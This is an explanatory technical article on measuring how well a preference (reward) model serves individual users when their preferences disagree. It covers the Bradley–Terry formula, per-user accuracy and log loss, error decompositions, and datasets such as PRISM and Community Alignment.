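# Measuring how well a preference model serves each user when users disagree

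## What a preference model predicts and why one score can mislead

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two AI answers a person will prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The higher the number, the more likely people are to choose that answer over another. Much of the technical literature calls it a reward model. Chatbot developers rely on preference models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) says a core intuition behind the method is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

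Developers usually sum up a preference model's quality in one accuracy figure, the share of recorded choices that it predicts correctly. Because the figure pools everyone's choices, an accuracy of 70 per cent could mean that the model is right 70 per cent of the time for each person, or that it is always right for seven people in ten and always wrong for the other three. Per-user evaluation distinguishes these cases. A user here is anyone whose preferences the model has to predict, including a paid annotator who never uses the finished product.

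### How developers collect comparisons and use the model

Preference data consists of comparisons, each recording one user's choice between two answers to the same prompt. Many comparisons come from paid annotators. According to Lambert, AI developers contract with data vendors, agree on long written instructions, and receive the annotators' work in weekly batches. Other comparisons come from ordinary use, when a chatbot shows a user two answers side by side and asks which is better.

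Annotators often answer on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the person chose and which they rejected. The chosen answer may be incorrect, because the annotator only had to judge it better than the other one. A ranking of several answers can also be split into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

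To build the preference model, developers typically take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a score. They then use it in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the system delivers the one with the highest score, without further training. Either way, the preference model's mistakes can affect the answers that people read.

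### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the score of answer A. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. It maps zero to 0.5, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0.

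Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69 per cent chance that a person will choose A. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, so a score has no meaning on its own.

No symbol in the formula stands for the person who chooses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the underlying assumption that one reward function accounts for everybody's choices. This assumption fails when people's preferences differ, or when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert still considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well in practice, which is plausible where differences in quality are clear.

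### Accuracy and log loss

Evaluators test a preference model on held-out comparisons, meaning comparisons that developers kept out of training. For comparison i, let y⁺ be the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of the n comparisons in which the chosen answer has the higher score:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

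The bold 1 equals one when the inequality holds and zero otherwise. Researchers can apply the formula to one user's comparisons at a time, as *One Adapts to Any* (2026) does before averaging over users.

Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are. Log loss takes the gap into account:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

Log loss is also the quantity that standard training minimises. In the example above, a user who chooses A adds a loss of 0.37 and a user who chooses B adds 1.17. For reference, a model that gives every pair a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.69.

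Accuracy and log loss can disagree. Suppose that in three comparisons the model scores the chosen answer 0.8 higher, 0.1 higher and 2.0 lower than the other answer. Its accuracy is two out of three, but its log losses are 0.37, 0.64 and 2.13, averaging 1.05. That is worse than the 0.69 a coin toss would get, because the model was confident in its one wrong prediction.

Neither measure shows why a model succeeds. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a formatting error found while rerunning the public code for an earlier method called LoRe. The code stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer from punctuation alone. With the formatting fixed, held-out accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59.

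### What training loses with the user's identity

Preference datasets often start out with a user identifier on each comparison, but standard training doesn't use it. Some developers first merge the users' choices by majority vote (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *When Personalization Meets Reality*), which removes the minority's choices before training starts. Others keep every comparison but ignore who made it.

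Suppose 100 users judge the same pair of answers, and 70 choose A while 30 choose B. If the model assigns probability p to a user choosing A, its average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the score gap towards ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Very different populations could have produced those same choices.

| | Everyone wavers | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
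| How users choose | Each picks A 70% of the time | 70 always pick A, 30 always pick B |
| Fitted probability of A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy over all choices | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy for individual users | 70% for each | 100% for 70 users, 0% for 30 |
| Best accuracy for a model that knows the user | 70% | 100% |

The fitted model is the same in both columns, and it matches the left-hand one. In effect, training treats a settled disagreement between people as if each person were wavering at random. When the camps are the same size, the two scores are equal. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants a formal answer and another who wants a casual one. The model scores the two answers almost equally and satisfies neither user.

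*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls the standard practice "akin to postulating a single user" who holds the population's average preferences. In its example, users split 51 to 49 between two answers. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49 per cent of people every time, and one that alternates in proportion to the votes disappoints everyone about half the time. Let p(h) be the probability that user h prefers A, and E the average over users. A system that doesn't know the user can give the preferred answer at most a fraction max(E[p(h)], 1 − E[p(h)]) of the time. A system that knows the user can reach E[max(p(h), 1 − p(h))], which is never smaller. In the table, these two values are 0.7 and 0.7 on the left, and 0.7 and 1.0 on the right.

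With three or more answers, pooling may not even follow the majority. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over hidden differences between people amounts to a Borda count, which gives an option a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. If 51 users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst and 49 rank them B, C, A, a majority prefers A to either rival. But A gets 102 points and B gets 149, so a preference model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank B first.

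### Why two users' records differ

A preference model can predict one user's choices more accurately than another's even when both want the same things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are not ground truth in the way labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people make these judgments under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity. A gap in accuracy has four possible explanations, which need to be distinguished because they call for different remedies.

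Disagreement matters most for fairness when users differ in their values or tastes, and the amount of this disagreement varies enormously between datasets. Dong and colleagues compared three. In P-SOUPS, simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes disagree on virtually every comparison. In a set of Reddit summaries, at least one of five annotators dissented on 49 per cent of comparisons, yet each annotator agreed with the majority vote 81 to 87 per cent of the time. In Personal-LLM, which simulates eight users with eight existing preference models, agreement with the majority ranged from 33 to 93 per cent, and a model trained on the merged data failed the user who agreed least with the majority. The dissent in Personal-LLM comes partly from how the researchers built the dataset, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Apparent differences in taste can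 also come from interpreting a word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement.

People also use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from 0 to 100 by about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Some raters bunch their ratings together, some spread them out, and some start from a higher baseline. Raj fitted a line for each rater, rating = α × score + β, pulling the estimates for individuals towards the population average. The typical error in predicting a person's ratings fell by 8.6 per cent and log loss on pairs by 5.7 per cent, though a minority of users accounted for most of the improvement in log loss. Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3 per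 cent, because stretching or shifting a user's scores cannot change which answer comes first so long as α is positive. An evaluator who looks only at log loss could therefore mistake a difference in how people use the scale for a difference in what they prefer.

Some users would choose differently if asked again, and a personalised model can learn little from such inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some responses express no preference at all. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

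The last explanation is that users who write their own prompts ask about different things. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that the same trait can shape both what people ask and what they like. Medical experts, for example, are more likely to ask about niche topics, to receive answers full of jargon, and to prefer such answers. Different prompts can also make accuracy differ between users who agree about everything. Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of everyday comparisons and 60 per cent of specialist ones. Its accuracy will be 62 per cent for a user with nine specialist prompts in ten, and 78 per cent for a user with one in ten. This 16-point gap comes from the subject matter, so better training data on specialist topics would reduce it more than personalisation would. Giving everyone the same prompts removes this source of difference but doesn't remove any real disagreement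 between users.

### Shared and personalised models

A shared model gives answer y to prompt x the same score, r(x, y), for every user. A personalised model's score, r(x, y, u), also depends on the user u. Dong and colleagues tested several ways to personalise a model: training a separate model for each person, putting a user identifier into the prompt, learning a numerical profile for each user alongside the shared part, and inferring a profile from the user's earlier choices. The last method can serve new users. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, and correctly predicted new users' choices about 70 per cent of the time after seeing ten choices from each. Dong and colleagues also found that personalisation could lower results on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20 per cent.

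The evidence from real people is much less encouraging so far. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's model into a shared part and an individual part, then set the individual part to zero to measure its contribution. On Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even when the test was restricted to users with at least 250 comparisons. They found no reliable gain on PRISM either. On simulated users with strong opposing tastes, a single shared direction scored 52 per cent, while each user's own direction scored 91. The method also recovered an artificial preference that they planted in the PRISM data, so it would probably have detected a strong signal of that form. It could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the model's representation of text does not capture. The result is therefore better evidence of what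 this method could extract from these records than of whether people differ.

### What an evaluator has to settle

Lambert lists the treatment of disagreement between annotators, as noise or as signal, among the open questions of the field. For a particular model and a particular set of users, an evaluator can break that question into smaller ones, roughly in this order:

1. What counts as the model's error for one user, and on which comparisons?
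2. Do the data contain enough comparisons from each user, on suitable prompts, to show it?
3. Should every comparison carry equal weight in the average, or every user?
4. How widely do the errors spread, and how badly does the model serve the people at the bottom?
5. How much of that spread would chance produce anyway?
6. Does a user with a high error have unusual preferences, or answer inconsistently?
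7. Does the model do worse for groups that the evaluator named in advance?
8. Which poorly served users belong to no group that anyone thought to name?
9. Do users with a high error in fact receive worse answers?
10. Which conclusions can the results support?

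## Defining the error for one user

A user's error is the loss that a preference model incurs, on average, over that person's comparisons. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, define it as a conditional expectation:

$$E_u(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,A,B),\, s\big) \mid u\big]$$

Here f(x, A, B) is the model's prediction for a pair of answers, s is what the user reported, and the loss function ℓ turns the mismatch between them into a number. The bar followed by u restricts the average to user u. With n_u held-out comparisons from that user, the estimate is their mean loss:

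$$\hat{E}_u(f) = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u} \ell(f_i, s_i)$$

A user's error depends on which comparisons are averaged. Averaging over the user's own prompts measures how well the model predicts that person's preferences in ordinary use. A common set of prompts is better for comparing users' errors, because the subject matter is the same for everyone.

It also matters whether the model has trained on the same person's earlier choices. Barreto and colleagues distinguish intra-user generalisation, to new comparisons from people in the training data, from inter-user generalisation, to people outside it. The preference model that Raj trained on PRISM correctly predicted 64.0 per cent of choices by people outside its training data, and 68.3 per cent in a cohort made up mostly of people in it. The two groups also judged different pairs, so training on the same users may explain only part of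 the gap. An evaluator should still report results for the two kinds of user separately.

### Wrong choices, log loss and squared error

The simplest loss counts wrong choices, so the error for one user is one minus the model's accuracy on that user's choices. Gowaikar and colleagues used this loss for 22 people who compared street views of Montreal, although the participants had given graded scores between −1 and 1. They plotted the scores of three participants and found clear differences in how each person used the scale. Counting wrong choices removes most of these differences because it uses only the direction of each score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a system needs only the order of the answers to pick the best one.

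Log loss uses the probability itself. If a user would choose A with probability q and the model predicts p, the slope of the expected loss with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is zero only at p = q, so the model does best by predicting the user's true probability, just as it did best at 0.7 for the population that split 70 to 30. The same holds for the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and an outcome coded as 1 or 0. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves both results for AI judges that report a probability. (The log loss in Gowaikar and colleagues' paper lacks its minus sign, so anyone who copies the formula will rank users backwards.)

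Log loss has no upper limit, so one bad prediction can greatly raise the mean for a user with few comparisons. If the model gave an answer a 0.1 per cent chance and the user chose it, that comparison adds 6.9 to the user's total, about as much as ten comparisons where the model gave each answer a 50 per cent chance. For a user with 20 comparisons, it raises the mean by 0.35. *Judging with Confidence* limits this effect by capping the probabilities. The Brier score needs no cap because it never exceeds 1.

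The share of wrong choices and log loss both ignore how much each choice mattered to the user. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry formula assigns the two improvements the same value. Suppose three comparisons are worth 100, 0.2 and 0.2 to a user. If we count wrong choices, a model that gets only the important comparison wrong has an error of one third, while a model that gets only the two trivial ones wrong has an error of two thirds.

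To measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures was worth 6.34, while replacing an account of the nuclear family with a slightly more informative one was worth 0.13. The annotators said that naming a price took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing an answer. A model trained on these prices predicted held-out prices with a squared error 56 per cent lower than a model trained on choices alone. This suggests that the prices contain information that choices lack, but the annotators did not actually pay, and five people are too few to show how prices vary across a population.

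Squared error, (f − s)², is the usual loss for prices and ratings. It reflects how strong each user's preferences are, but also how that user tends to use the scale. If one user spreads ratings five times as widely as another, the same proportional mistake produces 25 times the squared error. Evaluators can reduce this problem by dividing each user's values by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum suggest for prices.

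A low value on one loss doesn't guarantee a low value on another. Suppose a user rates two answers 60 and 61. Predictions of 61 and 60 are each off by one point but put the answers in the wrong order, while predictions of 0 and 100 order them correctly but miss by 60 and 39 points. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a model can have no pairwise errors and an arbitrarily large squared error, and that a small squared error does not ensure a small pairwise error.

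### A good forecast for the population can be a bad one for each user

In the earlier example, 70 per cent of users always prefer A and 30 per cent always prefer B. A shared model that predicts a 0.7 chance of A is calibrated, meaning that outcomes it predicts with 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time. Its log loss is −ln 0.7 for a user who picks A and −ln 0.3 for a user who picks B.

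| Loss | Users who pick A | Users who pick B | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Log loss | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

This prediction has the lowest average log loss and Brier score of any shared prediction, but it is calibrated for neither group, because one group always picks A and the other always picks B. For the users who pick B, it scores worse than a prediction of 50% would.

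Some evaluations take the population's split as the target, so they don't measure this difference. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured how far a preference model's prediction lay from the share of people who would prefer each answer. By this standard, a prediction of 0.7 would be perfect in the example above, regardless of how well it served the users who pick B. The average distance was 0.26 where a prompt had several good answers and 0.16 where it had one. The test was small, with 150 pairs and three annotators who guessed how ten people would vote.

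Checking calibration against the majority's choice penalizes a model that correctly predicts how users split. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) points out that a classifier which reproduces people's judgments exactly will always match the majority vote, but with less than full confidence when people disagree. The usual test then marks it as badly calibrated. Suppose 70% of users pick A, and a developer responds to the test by raising the predicted probability of A from 0.7 to 0.99. Log loss falls to 0.01 for the users who pick A but rises to 4.61 for those who pick B, and the average more than doubles, to 1.39. The number of wrong choices does not change, so an evaluator who tracks only accuracy would miss the harm.

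### The lowest error a shared model can reach

Suppose a share p of users prefers A to B. If a system gives A with probability t, the expected share of users who get the wrong answer is

$$t(1-p) + (1-t)p$$

This is linear in t, so it is lowest at one end, where the system always gives the same answer. The lowest possible error for a shared answer is therefore min(p, 1 − p), or 0.30 in the 70/30 case.

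The floor for a whole test set is the average of the floors for its pairs. If users split 70 to 30 on half the pairs and 95 to 5 on the rest, the floor is (0.30 + 0.05)/2 = 0.175, and no shared model can predict more than 82.5 per cent of choices when every user judges every pair. A preference model may fall short of that, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can match all three preferences.

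The floor applies to the average error over users, and an individual's error can be far above or below it. If a developer always gave B, the error would fall to zero for users who pick B, but the average would rise from 0.30 to 0.70.

Log loss has a floor too, which follows from setting the prediction equal to p:

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is 0.20 when users split 95 to 5, 0.61 when they split 70 to 30, and 0.69 when they split evenly. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a more general bound for a population made up of K hidden groups, each with at least a share ρ of the users. However flexible the shared model, its log loss is at least

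$$2\rho K\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_K)\big] + H$$

where p_k is the average probability of a given choice in group k and H is an entropy term. The bound rises as the groups' probabilities move apart. In the 70/30 case the variance term is 2 × 0.3 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.30, about half of the exact floor of 0.61. The formula is thus more useful as a proof that extra data cannot remove the loss than as an estimate of its size.

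### Splitting a user's error into three parts

A high error for one person may come from that person's inconsistency, from the model having to give everyone the same answer, or from faults that a better shared model would correct. Separating these causes starts with the person's primary label, which *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines as the judgment they would give most often if they considered the same item attentively many times without remembering their earlier replies.

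Let c be the probability that a user gives their primary choice on a pair, so that c is at least 0.5. Let m be the best shared answer, the one that is right most often across all users. The user's rate of wrong choices is then

$$E_u(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[1-c]}_{\text{inconsistency}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(2c-1)\,\mathbf{1}\{m \neq \text{primary choice}\}\big]}_{\text{cost of sharing}} + \underbrace{E_u(f)-E_u(m)}_{\text{removable error}}$$

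A model that always predicted each user's primary choice would still be wrong whenever the user departed from it, which happens at a rate of 1 − c. Where the best shared answer goes against the user's primary choice, the error on that pair rises from 1 − c to c, an increase of 2c − 1. The rest of the user's error is the gap between the actual model and the best shared one.

For example, the model might be wrong 33 per cent of the time for each of three users, Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana and Ben each give their primary choice 90 per cent of the time, and Cleo does so 70 per cent of the time. Ana's primary choice differs from the best shared answer on 20 per cent of pairs, while Ben's and Cleo's each differ on 5 per cent.

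| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Cost of sharing | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Removable error | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Total error (%) | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Per-user error alone cannot distinguish Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana would gain most from a personalised model and Ben from a better shared one. Neither model would help Cleo much, although clearer instructions might make Cleo's answers more consistent.

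Removable error can be negative for an individual user, although its average over all users cannot. For example, if a model's answer matches Ana's preference instead of the majority's, the model serves her better than the best shared answer would.

The same split works for log loss, except that sharing now adds error for the 70 users who prefer A. It adds no wrong choices for them, but it raises each one's log loss by 0.36 because the model gives A a probability below 1.

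Gordon and colleagues estimated the highest accuracy that a single answer per item could reach in several classification tasks, first against every recorded label and then against "primary" labels, which exclude annotators' estimated inconsistency. When 26 crowd workers judged the credibility of news articles, this ceiling rose from 49.1 to 62.6 per cent. Inconsistency therefore accounted for some of the apparent disagreement, but the majority's label still differed from 37.4 per cent of the primary labels. For adult content on web pages, the ceiling rose only from 79.1 to 79.5 per cent, which suggests that the disagreement there was stable.

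These percentages come from classification tasks, so they do not carry over to preference models. They also depend on how the researchers estimated inconsistency. For adult content, the figure was 79.5 per cent when they used items that annotators had labelled more than once, and 83.5 per cent when they inferred inconsistency from patterns across annotators. On a sample of toxicity judgments with at least three labels from the same person, the correction moved accuracy only 27 per cent of the way towards the value based on each person's most common label.

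Later work estimates a separate error rate for each annotator, which suits per-user evaluation better. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) assumes that annotator a reports a real signal with probability 1 − ε_a and noise with probability ε_a. If the claim that a classifier attains a given share of the ceiling holds under the most conservative estimates, the paper makes that claim. Otherwise, it reports a range. The same rule would be sensible for removable error, since any mistake in estimating c also changes the removable error.

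Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical annotator routinely gives conflicting scores on similar prompts. Annotators are also less consistent when two answers are close in quality. Assuming that answer quality is normally distributed, Sun and colleagues calculated that annotators of fixed ability label 67.5 per cent of pairs correctly at one level of variance in quality, and 84.3 per cent when the variance is ten times as large. A test set full of near-identical answers will therefore raise every user's error, regardless of the model.

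### What a slope and an offset for each user can change

PEBS, Raj's adjustment for rating habits, shows how much the choice of loss can affect a conclusion. Written out in full, the line for each user is:

$$s_{ui} = \alpha_u\, r(x_i, y_i) + \beta_u + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

The slope α_u is the number of rating points the user adds for each extra unit of model score. The offset β_u is the rating the user gives to an answer with a score of zero, and ε_ui is the difference between the user's actual rating and the line. Shrinkage, the pull towards the population average, is stronger for users with few ratings, and some users gave only six.

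The test covered 1,394 PRISM users. Raj fitted the lines on four fifths of each user's ratings, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every rating had been predicted. The error below is the root mean squared error, in points on the scale from 0 to 100.

| Prediction | Rating error | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all users | 25.52 | 0.6834 |
| A line for each user, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 0.6834 |

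Fitting a separate line for each user without shrinkage gave an error of 23.73, so most of the improvement came from treating users separately. The 8.6 per cent reduction in error fell to 7.6 per cent when Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.9 per cent when the test ratings came from a conversation not used in the fitting. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28.1 per cent of users.

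Most of the gain came from the offsets. Adjusting them alone cut the error by 7.5 per cent, while adjusting the slopes alone cut it by 0.7 per cent. The offsets helped even after Raj shuffled the model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers. PEBS had largely learned how generously each person rates, which helps predict a rating but not which of two answers the person will choose.

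Accuracy could not have improved, because a line with a positive slope keeps answers in the same order. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, a slope of 10 and an offset of 50 give ratings of 62 and 54, so A still comes first. The same holds for any strictly increasing function. All but one of the 1,394 users had a positive slope. The other user's slope was −0.33, which did not change accuracy at four decimal places.

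The 5.7 per cent fall in log loss was an average over pairs, and the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of users with unusual offsets, on hard pairs. That explanation does not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses the difference between two scores for the same user:

$$(\alpha_u r_A + \beta_u) - (\alpha_u r_B + \beta_u) = \alpha_u(r_A - r_B)$$

The offset cancels within a pair, so only the slope can affect the pair's log loss. Unusual offsets also poorly predict unusual slopes, since the correlation between the two was only 0.09.

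A more likely reason is that log loss rises steeply with confident mistakes. Suppose the scores differ by 2 on every pair, and a user's fitted slope halves that gap to 1. The loss on each wrong prediction then falls from 2.13 to 1.31, while the loss on each correct one rises from 0.13 to 0.31. If the model is right about this user 60 per cent of the time, the average loss falls from 0.93 to 0.71. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.41. The loss changes little for users whose slopes are near the average. A few people for whom the model had been much too confident can therefore produce most of the average gain.

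### Which loss to use

The loss should match how the developer will use the scores. Best-of-N sampling uses only their order, so counting wrong choices is the natural measure. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because the training algorithm balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the original language model.

| Purpose | Loss | Main risk |
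|---|---|---|
| Comparing users, or choosing among answers | Wrong choices | Trivial and serious errors count the same |
| Training a language model, or acting on the model's confidence | Log loss with capped probabilities | A few confident errors can dominate a user's average |
| Predicting the rating a person will give | Squared error | Rating habits can pass for preferences |
| Deciding which errors to correct first | Squared error on stated strength of preference | People may state strength unreliably |

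For most audits, it makes sense to calculate both wrong choices and log loss for each user. If the model's accuracy for a user is ordinary but its log loss is high, it is probably too confident about that user, and changing the slope may be enough. If its accuracy is low, no increasing transformation of the scores will raise it, and the evaluator needs to find out whether the user is more like Ana, Ben or Cleo.

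## Collecting data that can show per-user error

An evaluator can calculate per-user errors only from data that link each comparison to the person who made it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness contain 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, but no labels showing who made each one. An evaluator can use these data to calculate a pooled error, but not the error for each annotator.

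The identifier also has to stay with one person, though it can be a pseudonym. If someone gets a new identifier when they switch devices, their data is split between two apparent users. If a family shares an account, their different tastes seem to belong to one inconsistent user.

Each user must supply enough comparisons that their measured error isn't mostly due to chance. Several users should judge some of the same pairs, because otherwise a user with a high error may simply have asked harder questions. Each user should also see a few pairs twice, to show how often they reverse a choice and so how accurate any model could be for them. Repeated pairs are rare in practice, and Dong and colleagues point out that consistency is hard to measure directly without them.

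### Answers that give users something to disagree about

A dataset can still hide disagreement if the candidate answers are too alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, both kinds of user may choose the same one, and a preference model will appear to serve both equally well.

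They tested how often this happens. They first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. They then sampled sets of four answers to the same prompts from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30 per cent contained one that put economic and physical security first. When they instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values in a single request, these shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent. They call the technique negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely in the same set.

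Pairs of varied answers make differences between users easier to detect, but they also produce more disagreement than people would meet in ordinary use. An evaluator who wants to know both whether the model captures those differences and how often it errs in ordinary use needs varied pairs and typical pairs, and should report the errors on each separately.

### The main datasets

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons | Several users on the same pair? |
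|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | Median of 19 per user | No |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | Median of 67 per user | 2,582 prompts have at least 10 annotators |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 annotators | 179,000 in total | Yes |
| PersonalLLM | Any number, simulated | Up to 28,000 per user on test prompts | Yes |
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 53,000 in total | Yes |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited only English speakers and asked each to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about the participant's values and two on a controversial matter. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. The two answers in these later pairs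 were more alike than the opening answers, and their scores were closer.

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset is better suited to studying ordinary use than to comparing users. Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics and found some significant links between participants' backgrounds and the topics they chose, although people of varied backgrounds wrote about every topic.

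Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built after their survey, has more data per person and much more overlap. Annotators chose one of four answers, sometimes to a preset prompt and sometimes to their own. In the first turn, the four answers were three deliberately varied ones and an ordinary one from a Llama model. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

The counts for these two datasets depend on whether the unit is a turn or a pair of answers. The median of 19 for PRISM counts each turn once, but an opening turn with four rated answers makes six pairs, and each later turn, with two answers, makes one. A participant with six conversations of three turns each would therefore contribute 18 turns and 48 pairs. In Community Alignment, choosing one answer out of four implies three pairs, which helps explain how Eldagla and colleagues could work with a median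 of 225 pairs per user (they also dropped users with fewer than 50). Pairs from the same turn share answers, so 48 pairs carry less information than 48 separate choices.

Reddit TL;DR consists of Reddit posts, each with two summaries for annotators to compare. Dong and colleagues kept only the five annotators who had labelled the most. That gives ample data on each, but we can learn little from five prolific annotators about how preferences vary among readers.

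The last two datasets contain no human users. For PersonalLLM, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts and scored every answer with ten existing preference models. A simulated user i is a weighted mixture of the ten:

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{ib}\, r_b(x,y)$$

Here r_b is the score from model b, and w_ib is the weight that user i gives it. A single setting controls how the researcher draws the weights. At one extreme, each user closely resembles one of the ten models, and at the other, all users have much the same preferences. The researcher therefore partly decides how much users disagree, and Zollo and colleagues do not present their users as faithful copies of people. Their test gave each of 1,000 users a single prompt, which is too few to measure per-user error. But a simulated user can judge every answer, so 1,000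 test prompts with eight answers each would give 28,000 pairs for each user.

P-SOUPS gives its simulated users opposing preferences on expertise, informativeness and style. Dong and colleagues describe eight combinations of these preferences but list only six users. Simulated users never contradict themselves, so both datasets are useful for checking that a method works, but results on them are a poor guide to how well it would work on people.

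### Checking whether users disagree

Before anyone trains a personalised model, Dong and colleagues recommend measuring how much there is to personalise. They call a comparison contested if any user departs from the others, and highly contested if at least 30 per cent depart from the majority. They also calculate each user's agreement with the majority vote:

$$a_u = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{choice of } u \text{ on pair } i = \text{majority choice on pair } i\big]$$

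They class a user with a value below 0.5 as a minority user.

| Dataset | Contested | Highly contested | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 0.81–0.87 |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 0.33–0.93 |
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 0.51–0.59 |

The contested share is easy to misread because it can be high even when most users agree. In the eight-user version of PersonalLLM that Dong and colleagues tested, one user opposed the majority on 67 per cent of pairs, which would be enough to make those pairs contested even if the other seven users agreed about everything. The share also grows with the number of judges. If each judge makes a random error on one pair in ten, at least one of five will dissent on 41 per cent of pairs, and at least one of ten on 65 per cent.

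Agreement with the majority is more informative because it sets a limit on what personalisation can add:

$$\text{room}_u = \text{noise ceiling}_u - a_u$$

The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach for a user, and a_u is the accuracy a shared model reaches for that user by always predicting the majority's choice. The difference is the error caused by sharing one model, as defined in the earlier decomposition.

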